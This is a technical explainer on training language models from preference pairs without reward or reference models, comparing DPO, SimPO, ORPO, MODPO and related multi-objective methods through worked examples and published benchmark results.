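# Aligning language models to several preferences at once without reward or reference models

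## What are reward models, reference models and preference dimensions?

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training, usually a late one, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. The training data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred (the winner) and one not (the loser). Most methods also run one or two extra models during training. A reward model scores answers, and a reference model limits how far training can move the main model from where it started. Several research groups have tried to do without these extra models. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses neither while training for several criteria at once, such as helpfulness and correctness.

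### From a pair to a probability

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer is three hundred words long and covers blotting, cold water, salt, washing temperature and why the shirt should stay out of the dryer. The other is only "Blot it and rinse with cold water." A rater who wants to save the shirt marks the long answer as better.

To learn from that mark, a training method needs a link between "this one won" and some number it can adjust. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of the winner $y_w$ beating the loser $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

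$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two gives 88%, and a deficit of one gives 27%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, a property used later in this report.

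The model predicts a probability rather than a definite choice, which suits the data because people often disagree about which answer is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired to compare answers for its InstructGPT models agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

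### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

That same project used the recipe known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and every ranking broke down into pairs (nine outputs make 36). On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its loss for a pair is

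$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter system, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model of the full size could be unstable.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. The score is not the whole objective, though. The policy maximises

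$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the one have moved from those of the other. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If the policy has become about 150 times as likely as the reference to write some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer forfeits half a point of reward.

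The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those it learned from. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Direct Preference Optimization* and add that the penalty keeps the answers varied, whereas a policy trained only to maximize reward might collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

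All this takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. The policy must also generate new answers throughout training.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the same objective and finds that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward function, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form:

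$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula looks useless in practice. But solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

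The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and there the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

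The implicit reward $s(x,y)$ is a score computed from token probabilities rather than by a reward model. It equals $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. The margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's.

In the wine stain example, again with invented numbers, the policy and the reference model are identical before training, and both give the long answer a log-probability of −200 and the short one −12. Long answers have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the policy gives the long answer −196 and the short one −13. The log-ratios are now +4 and −1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47. A pair that the implicit rewards rank wrongly gets more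 weight in the update than one they rank correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO therefore needs no reward model, no value model and no fresh answers during training, but it still needs the reference model. Estimates of the extra memory and time this requires differ considerably. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on machine translation, estimates that it doubles both. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) measured the difference by comparing an ordinary DPO implementation with its own method, which has no reference model. On eight H100 GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the run without a reference model took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU.

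The measured saving is so much smaller because a frozen model needs relatively little memory and time. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives figures for a model of 8 billion parameters at 32-bit precision. The weights take about 30 GiB, the gradients another 30, and the optimiser's running averages 60. The reference model needs only the weights, so it adds a quarter to that total, before counting the intermediate results that training also stores. It also adds relatively little time, because it performs only a forward pass, which computes the probabilities. The policy also needs a backward pass, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about twice as long. The translation paper trained only 12 million added parameters on top of 13 billion frozen ones, so the gradients and optimiser state took very little memory. "Twice the memory" was therefore probably more accurate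 there than it is for full training.

The weights alone of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 70 to 140 GB, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But developers can avoid most of the memory burden of a reference model if neither it nor the dataset changes during training. The reference log-probability of each answer is then fixed, so they can compute all of them once, store them, and unload the model. Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO would then match their method on memory, though they add that this is not standard practice. Memory alone is therefore a weaker reason to abandon the reference model than it first appears.

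### When "better" means more than one thing

Which answer wins a pair can depend on the criterion. Of the two wine-stain answers, the long, complete one wins on helpfulness and the short, incomplete one wins on brevity. Each such criterion is a preference dimension, and a pair with different winners on two dimensions is a reversed pair.

Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with requests for harmful content, where a helpful answer differs from a harmless one. They prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked their labellers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left the harder design question to later work.

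With several dimensions, each gets its own loss. The simplest way to train on all of them is a weighted sum (also called linear scalarisation), which for helpfulness and brevity is

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{help}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{brief}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brief}}, \qquad w_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{brief}} = 1$$

On a reversed pair the two losses pull the same margin in opposite directions, and the weights decide how the struggle comes out.

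Four made-up models show what can happen. Their scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better. The arithmetic is the same for losses, where lower is better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Brevity | Weighted sum, 50/50 | Weighted sum, 80/20 for helpfulness | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | No: B is better on both |

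Answers from A and C to the same prompt would tend to form a reversed pair. Answers from B and D would not, because B is better on both dimensions. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. B dominates D, and no model dominates A, B or C. Those three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no dimension can improve without another getting worse.

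The front does not determine whether A or C is better, because that depends on what people want. Some points on the front also cannot be reached by changing the weights. With equal weights, A and C tie at 5.5, and any other split raises one of them above that, so no choice of weights selects B, the even compromise. This result depends on these particular numbers (equal weights would have selected B if it had scored 6 and 6), but nothing guarantees that the same problem won't occur with real models.

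Training also has no table like this one to work from. It uses only the current model and the slope of each loss, and it takes small steps. The corresponding notion is a Pareto-critical point, where no small step improves every dimension to first order, meaning judged by the slopes alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give an equivalent test: some weighted average of the gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, is zero. If D had just two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (2, −1) and a brevity gradient of (−4, 2), then two thirds of the first plus one third of the second would be zero. Any small step that lowered one loss would raise the other, so D would be Pareto-critical even though B beats it outright. In smooth problems like these, every model on the true front passes the test, but many mediocre models can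 pass it too, so a proof that a method reaches a Pareto-critical point doesn't show that it reaches the front.

### "Reward-free" and "reference-free"

Reward-free training uses no reward model, but it may still use a reference model, as DPO does. Reference-free training uses no reference model.

| Method | Reward model during training | Reference model during training |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes |
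| DPO | No | Yes |
| RACO | No | Yes |
| SimPO | No | No |
| AMoPO | No | No |

RACO, Chen and colleagues' method for conflicting dimensions, has "reward-free" in its full name, but its loss contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as DPO's does. Their comparison of methods marks both RACO and AMoPO as reward-free and has no column for the reference model, so a reader could easily assume that the two need the same models. All of these methods still compute an implicit reward, even those called reward-free. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses "reference-free" in an unrelated sense from machine translation, where it describes scoring a translation without a human translation to compare it with.

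The labels "reward-free" and "reference-free" describe only the training run, not how the preference pairs were made. The preferred answers may be chosen by human raters or by a judge model, meaning a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Liu and colleagues train with neither a reward model nor a reference model, but they had GPT-4o score every answer for how well it followed instructions, alongside the helpfulness and correctness scores that came with their dataset. In one of their set-ups, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and had PairRM, a small ranking model, pick the best and the worst. Scoring answers once, before training, takes far less computation than running a reward model throughout training, but any bias in the scorer passes into the pairs. The scorer's quality can also affect the results. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a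 stronger reward model for the labelling, their reward-free method performed significantly better.

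## How can a model learn from preferences without a reference model, and what is lost?

Dropping the reference model saves only a modest amount of memory and time, so whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the policy learns without it. The reference model is better known for limiting the policy's drift, but it also serves a second function in DPO's loss, which any replacement must also serve.

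### What the reference model does inside DPO

Suppose the preferred answer in a pair has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 under the policy, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −0.9. The preferred answer is slightly more probable per token. But the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, which is −160 for the preferred answer and −90 for the rejected one. The rejected answer's total is higher by 70, mainly because it is shorter.

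DPO avoids this problem because its log-ratios start at zero for both answers, so the 70 points cancel. Meng and colleagues make the correction visible by rearranging DPO's loss. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability that the policy gives to a whole answer, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the one that the reference model gives. The loss for a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\,[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

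In this form, the reference model contributes one number per pair, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$, which is the winner's initial lead scaled by $\beta$. Here, with $\beta=0.1$, it is −7. The winner's current scaled lead also starts at −7, and any increase lowers the loss.

The same number limits drift, but only loosely. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the winner, which in the Bradley-Terry model means the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's. Averaged over those raters, DPO's loss is lowest when the margin is 1. With $\beta=0.1$, this means the winner's log-probability minus the loser's is 10 higher than under the reference model, and increasing it further raises the loss. But most datasets have only one verdict per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin gets.

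### SimPO: the average instead of the sum

SimPO handles length by dividing. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, times a constant $\beta$:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss then subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the winner's lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

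In the example, the winner now leads by 0.1 per token. With $\beta=2$, the rewards are −1.6 and −1.8, so the margin is 0.2 and the loss without a target is 0.598. A target of $\gamma=0.5$ lowers the input to the sigmoid to −0.3 and raises the loss to 0.854. The policy ranks this pair correctly either way, but with the target the loss stays above 0.693, the value for a tie without a target, until the winner leads by 0.25 per token.

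$\beta$ differs in both size and meaning between SimPO and DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, against the 0.01 to 0.1 that they tried for DPO. This is partly because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens while DPO sums them, and the averages are much smaller. In DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes moving away from the reference model. SimPO has no reference model, so $\beta$ only sets how quickly the loss flattens out as the preferred response's lead grows.

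The gradient for one pair shows what an update does:

$$-\beta\, s\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right),\qquad s=\sigma\big(\gamma-\text{margin}\big)$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. As in DPO, badly ranked pairs get the largest weight $s$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the example, $s$ is 0.45 without the target and 0.57 with it. Each token of the 200-token winner gets half the weight of each token of the 100-token loser, so neither answer outweighs the other by length alone. In DPO, every token has the same weight, so long answers can dominate the update.

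Meng and colleagues also prefer the average log-probability because the policy answers users without a reference model. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the losing answer had the higher average log-probability. This mismatch alone doesn't show that DPO's answers suffer, because a policy writes one token at a time and never compares the averages of two finished answers.

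SimPO's ablations give more direct evidence. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own and picks the better one. The scores are length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO scored 21.5%. Without length normalisation it scored 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and produced long, repetitive text. With the target $\gamma$ set to zero it scored 16.8%. On an instruction-tuned Mistral model, removing length normalisation lowered the score by about 13 points, but removing the target lowered it by only about one.

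As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the win rate rose and then fell, even though the policy ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly. The average log-probability of the preferred responses also dropped.

### ORPO and contrastive preference optimisation

Two slightly older methods also work without a reference model. Both add a supervised term that directly raises the log-probability of the preferred response, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

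Contrastive preference optimisation, the method from machine translation, keeps the sums, so its loss uses the whole-answer log-probabilities $\ell_\theta$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)-\lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w)$$

This is the rearranged DPO loss without $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$, plus the supervised term with weight $\lambda$. On the example pair with $\beta=0.1$, the number inside the sigmoid is −7 and the first term is 7.0, although the winner already has a higher average log-probability per token under the policy. If the loser's log-probability did not change, the winner's average would have to rise from −0.8 to −0.45 for the two totals to be equal. This effect of length matters less in translation than in chat, because two translations of one sentence usually have similar lengths.

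ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, does normalise for length. It first turns the average log-probability back into a probability, $p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$, and then compares odds, meaning $p/(1-p)$:

$$-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

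In the example, $p$ is 0.449 for the winner and 0.407 for the loser. The odds are 0.816 and 0.685, their logarithms differ by 0.175, and the preference term (with $\lambda=1$) is 0.610.

That looks like a different idea from SimPO, but it is very nearly the same one. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, prove that ORPO's preference term is never larger than

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right)$$

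This is SimPO's loss with no target margin and with $1/(1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x))$ in place of $\beta$. In the example, that factor is 1.69 and the bound is 0.612, while the true value is 0.610.

To prove the inequality, let $a$ be the winner's $p$ and $b$ the loser's. The log-odds difference and the bound's version of it, $\frac{1}{1-b}\log\frac{a}{b}$, are both zero when $a=b$. The derivative of the first minus the second with respect to $a$ is $\frac{1}{a}\big(\frac{1}{1-a}-\frac{1}{1-b}\big)$, which is positive when $a>b$, so the log-odds difference is the larger of the two. Zhao and colleagues assume that the winner's average is at least the loser's, but the inequality also holds without this assumption because the derivative is negative when $a<b$.

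In practice, then, ORPO differs from SimPO mostly in its supervised term, its lack of $\gamma$, and its fixed scale. Gorbatovski et al. (2025) tested the first and last of these in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The original ORPO, which trains on both terms at once with no separate fine-tuning stage, scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning first and then using only the preference term raised the score to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the supervised term after fine-tuning gave 13.4%. In a second set of experiments, they multiplied the log-odds by a tunable $\beta$, and tuning it added another 3.5 points. ORPO therefore performed best with a separate fine-tuning stage, which the published method does not have.

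### What keeps the policy in place instead

SimPO has neither a reference model nor a supervised term. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of task, and the general tendency of large models to learn new things without losing old ones with keeping the policy close to its starting point. They also train for only one pass through the data. They measured a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model on held-out preferred responses. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that in principle the policy could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

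A penalty for moving away from the reference model grows with the policy's distance from it, separately for each prompt. The learning rate and number of epochs don't fully replace this penalty, because they set the size and number of steps regardless of how far the policy has already moved. A small learning rate slows learning on pairs the policy has yet to learn just as much as on pairs where it has already moved too far.

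Length normalisation does only part of the reference model's other job. It corrects for answers that are improbable because they are long, but not for those that are improbable because they contain rare names or unusual phrasing. If 73% of raters prefer the winner, as in the earlier example, SimPO's loss with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ is lowest when the winner's average log-probability per token is 0.75 higher than the loser's, wherever the two answers started. The example pair starts with a lead of 0.1, so the lead must grow by 0.65. A pair whose winner is full of drug names might start at −1.0, so its lead must grow by 1.75. DPO would change the log-probability gap by the same amount for both pairs.

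One can also read $\gamma$ as a substitute for the reference model. Zhao and colleagues derive SimPO from length-normalised DPO by replacing the reference model with an imaginary policy under which every winner leads its loser by the same amount per token. They also tried mixing this policy with the real starting model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Length-normalised DPO scored 44.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with only the real reference model, and 47.5% with a mixture that gave the real one a weight of one quarter. They present the mixture as better than either extreme, but their best-tuned SimPO run, which uses no real reference model, scored 48.4%, and the mixture matched it (48.5%) only after they also adjusted the learning-rate warm-up. With Llama-3-70B as a second judge, the mixture did score higher than SimPO, by 63.4% to 60.9%.

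The supervised term guards against a different problem, which is that training can widen the margin while making the winner less probable. Suppose the average log-probabilities in the example fall from −0.8 and −0.9 to −2.8 and −3.4. The margin grows from 0.2 to 1.2 and the loss falls, but the typical probability of a token in the winner drops from 45% to 6%. The policy is now less likely to write either answer, and the lost probability has gone to other texts that no rater has seen. Neither SimPO's loss nor DPO's penalizes this, because both depend only on a difference between the two answers. The supervised term does, because it increases whenever the winner becomes less probable. DPO has this problem even with a reference model, so the supervised term is more an added protection than a replacement for the reference model.

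### How the two kinds of loss compare

In 2024 Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts that does not correct for length. When they used a stronger reward model to label the preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO led by only 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, and the two methods tied on AlpacaEval 2 when scores were not adjusted for length.

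Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the losses, using about 651 GPU-days for all their experiments. They put eight methods through the same two stages, fine-tuning and then preference training, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, usually with several learning rates. SimPO was tuned less than the other methods on the 8B model, where they followed earlier advice and used one learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$. It still had the highest Arena-Hard score on that model, 21.5%, compared with 20.9% for ORPO and 19.0% for DPO, but the intervals are about two points either way and overlap. On summarising Reddit posts with a 3B model, GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's summary to the existing one in 91.2% of cases, SimPO's in 91.6% and ORPO's in 90.2%. These results are too close to separate with 500 examples.

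Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiment used the same two datasets as one of Meng and colleagues' set-ups, but SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 2.5 points instead of 7.5. The base models differed slightly (Llama 3.1 and Llama 3), but DPO's $\beta$ may explain part of the gap. Meng and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01, while the best value Gorbatovski and colleagues found was 0.003, which hardly penalises moving away from the reference model. If $\beta$ does explain part of the gap, the reference model barely constrained the strongest DPO model in that comparison.

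Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more in their results than whether it used a reference model. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. On Arena-Hard at 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. Each group included methods with and without a reference model.

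A reference model may matter more when the starting model is weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated preference training from models fine-tuned on only part of their instruction data. With 1% to 5% of that data, DPO and another method with a reference model did better than the rest, and at 3% both SimPO and ORPO did worse than even a pointwise method. With about 10% or more, every method came within 5% of its full-data score. However, the team reused the settings that had worked best with all the data, so SimPO and ORPO may just have needed different ones.

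The worst result for SimPO comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented recipe for training chat models. *Tulu 3* compared methods by their average score on a range of tests, including mathematics and knowledge, rather than on chat alone. The starting model scored 55.7. SimPO lowered the score to 51.8 with one setting and 52.9 with another, and plain DPO lowered it to 55.2. Only length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, raised it, to 57.3.

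Length-normalised DPO uses the same averaging as SimPO but keeps the reference model. Comparing the two is still not a clean test of the reference model, because the team tried six settings for length-normalised DPO and only two for SimPO. The six scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, with a mean of 54.1. If the team had tried only two of those settings, chosen at random, it would have had a 40% chance of seeing no improvement over the starting model. Overtraining is unlikely to explain SimPO's poor result, however, because with its larger batches it took only a quarter as many steps as the best length-normalised run.

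Other attempts at the same test gave conflicting results. Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO on their two Mistral models. On one, whose training pairs had a strong length bias, DPO then performed almost as well as SimPO, but on the other it performed worse than before.

| Comparison | Score (%, except in the last row) | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
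| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 32.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct, 1 epoch | AlpacaEval 2 | 38.0 | – | 48.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, same model, 3 epochs | AlpacaEval 2 | 43.7 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | – | 21.5 |
| *Tulu 3*, early checkpoint, best run of each | Average over many tests | 55.2 | 57.3 | 52.9 |

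The two rows from Zhao and colleagues show how much the training schedule can affect results. SimPO led DPO by ten points after one epoch, but two more epochs improved DPO and hardly changed SimPO, which halved the gap. ORPO, which includes a supervised term, scored 22.9% after one epoch, the same as the model scored before training. On chat tests, leaving out the reference model lowers scores little or not at all when the settings are good. *Tulu 3* gives a reason to test other abilities as well.

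### Mathematics and general knowledge

Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found that many had got worse. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | Contrastive preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 | 33.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
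| Llama 3 8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

SimPO lost 11 points on average and DPO lost 8, so DPO's reference model did not prevent the loss. The two methods with a supervised term gained slightly on average. Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and the better-labelled pairs. GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Length-normalised DPO likewise lost about four points on AlpacaEval 2 when Zhao and colleagues added a supervised term. Such a term seems to protect mathematics performance but make chat performance considerably worse.

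Lowering the learning rate offers a better trade-off, at least on some models. After users complained that the released Llama model had got worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained it at lower rates. They used a different test set-up for GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so these scores can't be compared with those in the table above.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
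|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 0.000001 (the released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability and all of its general knowledge, but lowered its chat score by nine points. A small learning rate can therefore substitute for a limit on drift from the starting model, but the right rate depends on the model. The same high rate left the GSM8K score of Gemma 2 9B, Google's instruction-tuned model, unchanged at 87.4%. SimPO's training loss doesn't measure distance from the starting model, so a developer has to find the safe rate by testing abilities that the preference data may not cover.

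## How can one training loss cover several preference dimensions?

SimPO, ORPO and DPO each learn from one preference label per pair of answers. When raters compare the same two answers on helpfulness, correctness and other dimensions, they produce several labels, which a developer has to combine. Researchers have tried combining them in the reward, in the loss, in the parameters of trained models, in the prompt and in the order of training. Most of these methods need at least one extra model that SimPO does not.

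### Combining rewards: MODPO

In multi-objective RLHF, a developer trains one reward model per dimension and then trains the policy on the weighted sum of their scores. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, aim at the same policy without reinforcement learning. Their method, MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation), repeats DPO's derivation with the weighted sum in place of a single reward. With $s$ again standing for DPO's implicit reward, the best policy satisfies

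$$\sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y) = s(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose the preference pairs come from raters who judged helpfulness, which is dimension $k$. The Bradley-Terry probability for these pairs depends on $r_k$ alone. Solving the equation for $r_k$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $Z(x)$ as before, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w)-r_j(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

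The policy learns from the helpfulness pairs, and the reward models for the other dimensions change how large a margin it needs.

In an example with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness and $\beta=0.1$, 73% of raters prefer the winner on helpfulness, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1. If the winner also leads by 1 on harmlessness, the loss averaged over the raters is lowest when the policy has raised the winner's log-probability by 10 relative to the loser's. If the two answers tie on harmlessness, the best change is 5. If the winner trails by 1 on harmlessness, the two preferences cancel and the best change is zero.

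MODPO needs a reward model for every dimension except one, plus the reference model. The preference pairs don't change during training, so a developer could score them once and then unload the reward models. Each new set of preference weights needs its own training run, but the reward models can be reused. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or beat multi-objective RLHF with a third of the computation.

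### Combining losses

Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline, which they call DPO loss weighting. It computes DPO's loss on each dimension's preference pairs and takes a weighted sum of the losses, so it needs a reference model but no reward model.

Adding losses gives a different result from adding rewards. Suppose one answer's reward is 4 higher than another's on helpfulness, where 98% of raters prefer it, and 1 lower on harmlessness, where 27% do. With equal weights, MODPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.5, the average of the two reward differences. Loss weighting averages the two probabilities to 62.5%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.51. Raising the helpfulness lead from 4 to 8 would increase MODPO's margin by 2 but the loss-weighted margin by less than 0.1, because 98% is already close to the maximum.

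A later method, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, uses no weights. It maximises one primary dimension while requiring a minimum level on each of the others, on the grounds that there is no natural rate for trading one of people's objectives against another. It keeps a KL penalty.

### Combining models, prompts or training stages

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train a separate policy for each dimension, all from the same starting model, and then average the policies' parameters. Whoever deploys the model can choose the proportions afterwards, without more training. This works only if the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores. That condition fails for models trained from scratch, but it held in their experiments on fine-tuned models.

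In one experiment they trained LLaMA 7B to summarise news, with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the averaged models with policies trained separately on many weighted sums of the two rewards. They measured the area between each set of results and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The averaged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained ones 0.340. On Reddit posts the averaged models did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging the models from two training runs therefore worked about as well as training many policies separately. Zhou and colleagues tried the same averaging on two policies trained with DPO, which removes the reward models but still needs one training run per dimension.

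*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) specifies the trade-off between objectives in the prompt. The developer first fine-tunes the policy on answers whose prompts include target scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then applies a version of DPO that also uses those scores. A user can ask for a different trade-off by changing the scores. Without target scores, according to the paper, training pursues every objective at once and the objectives conflict.

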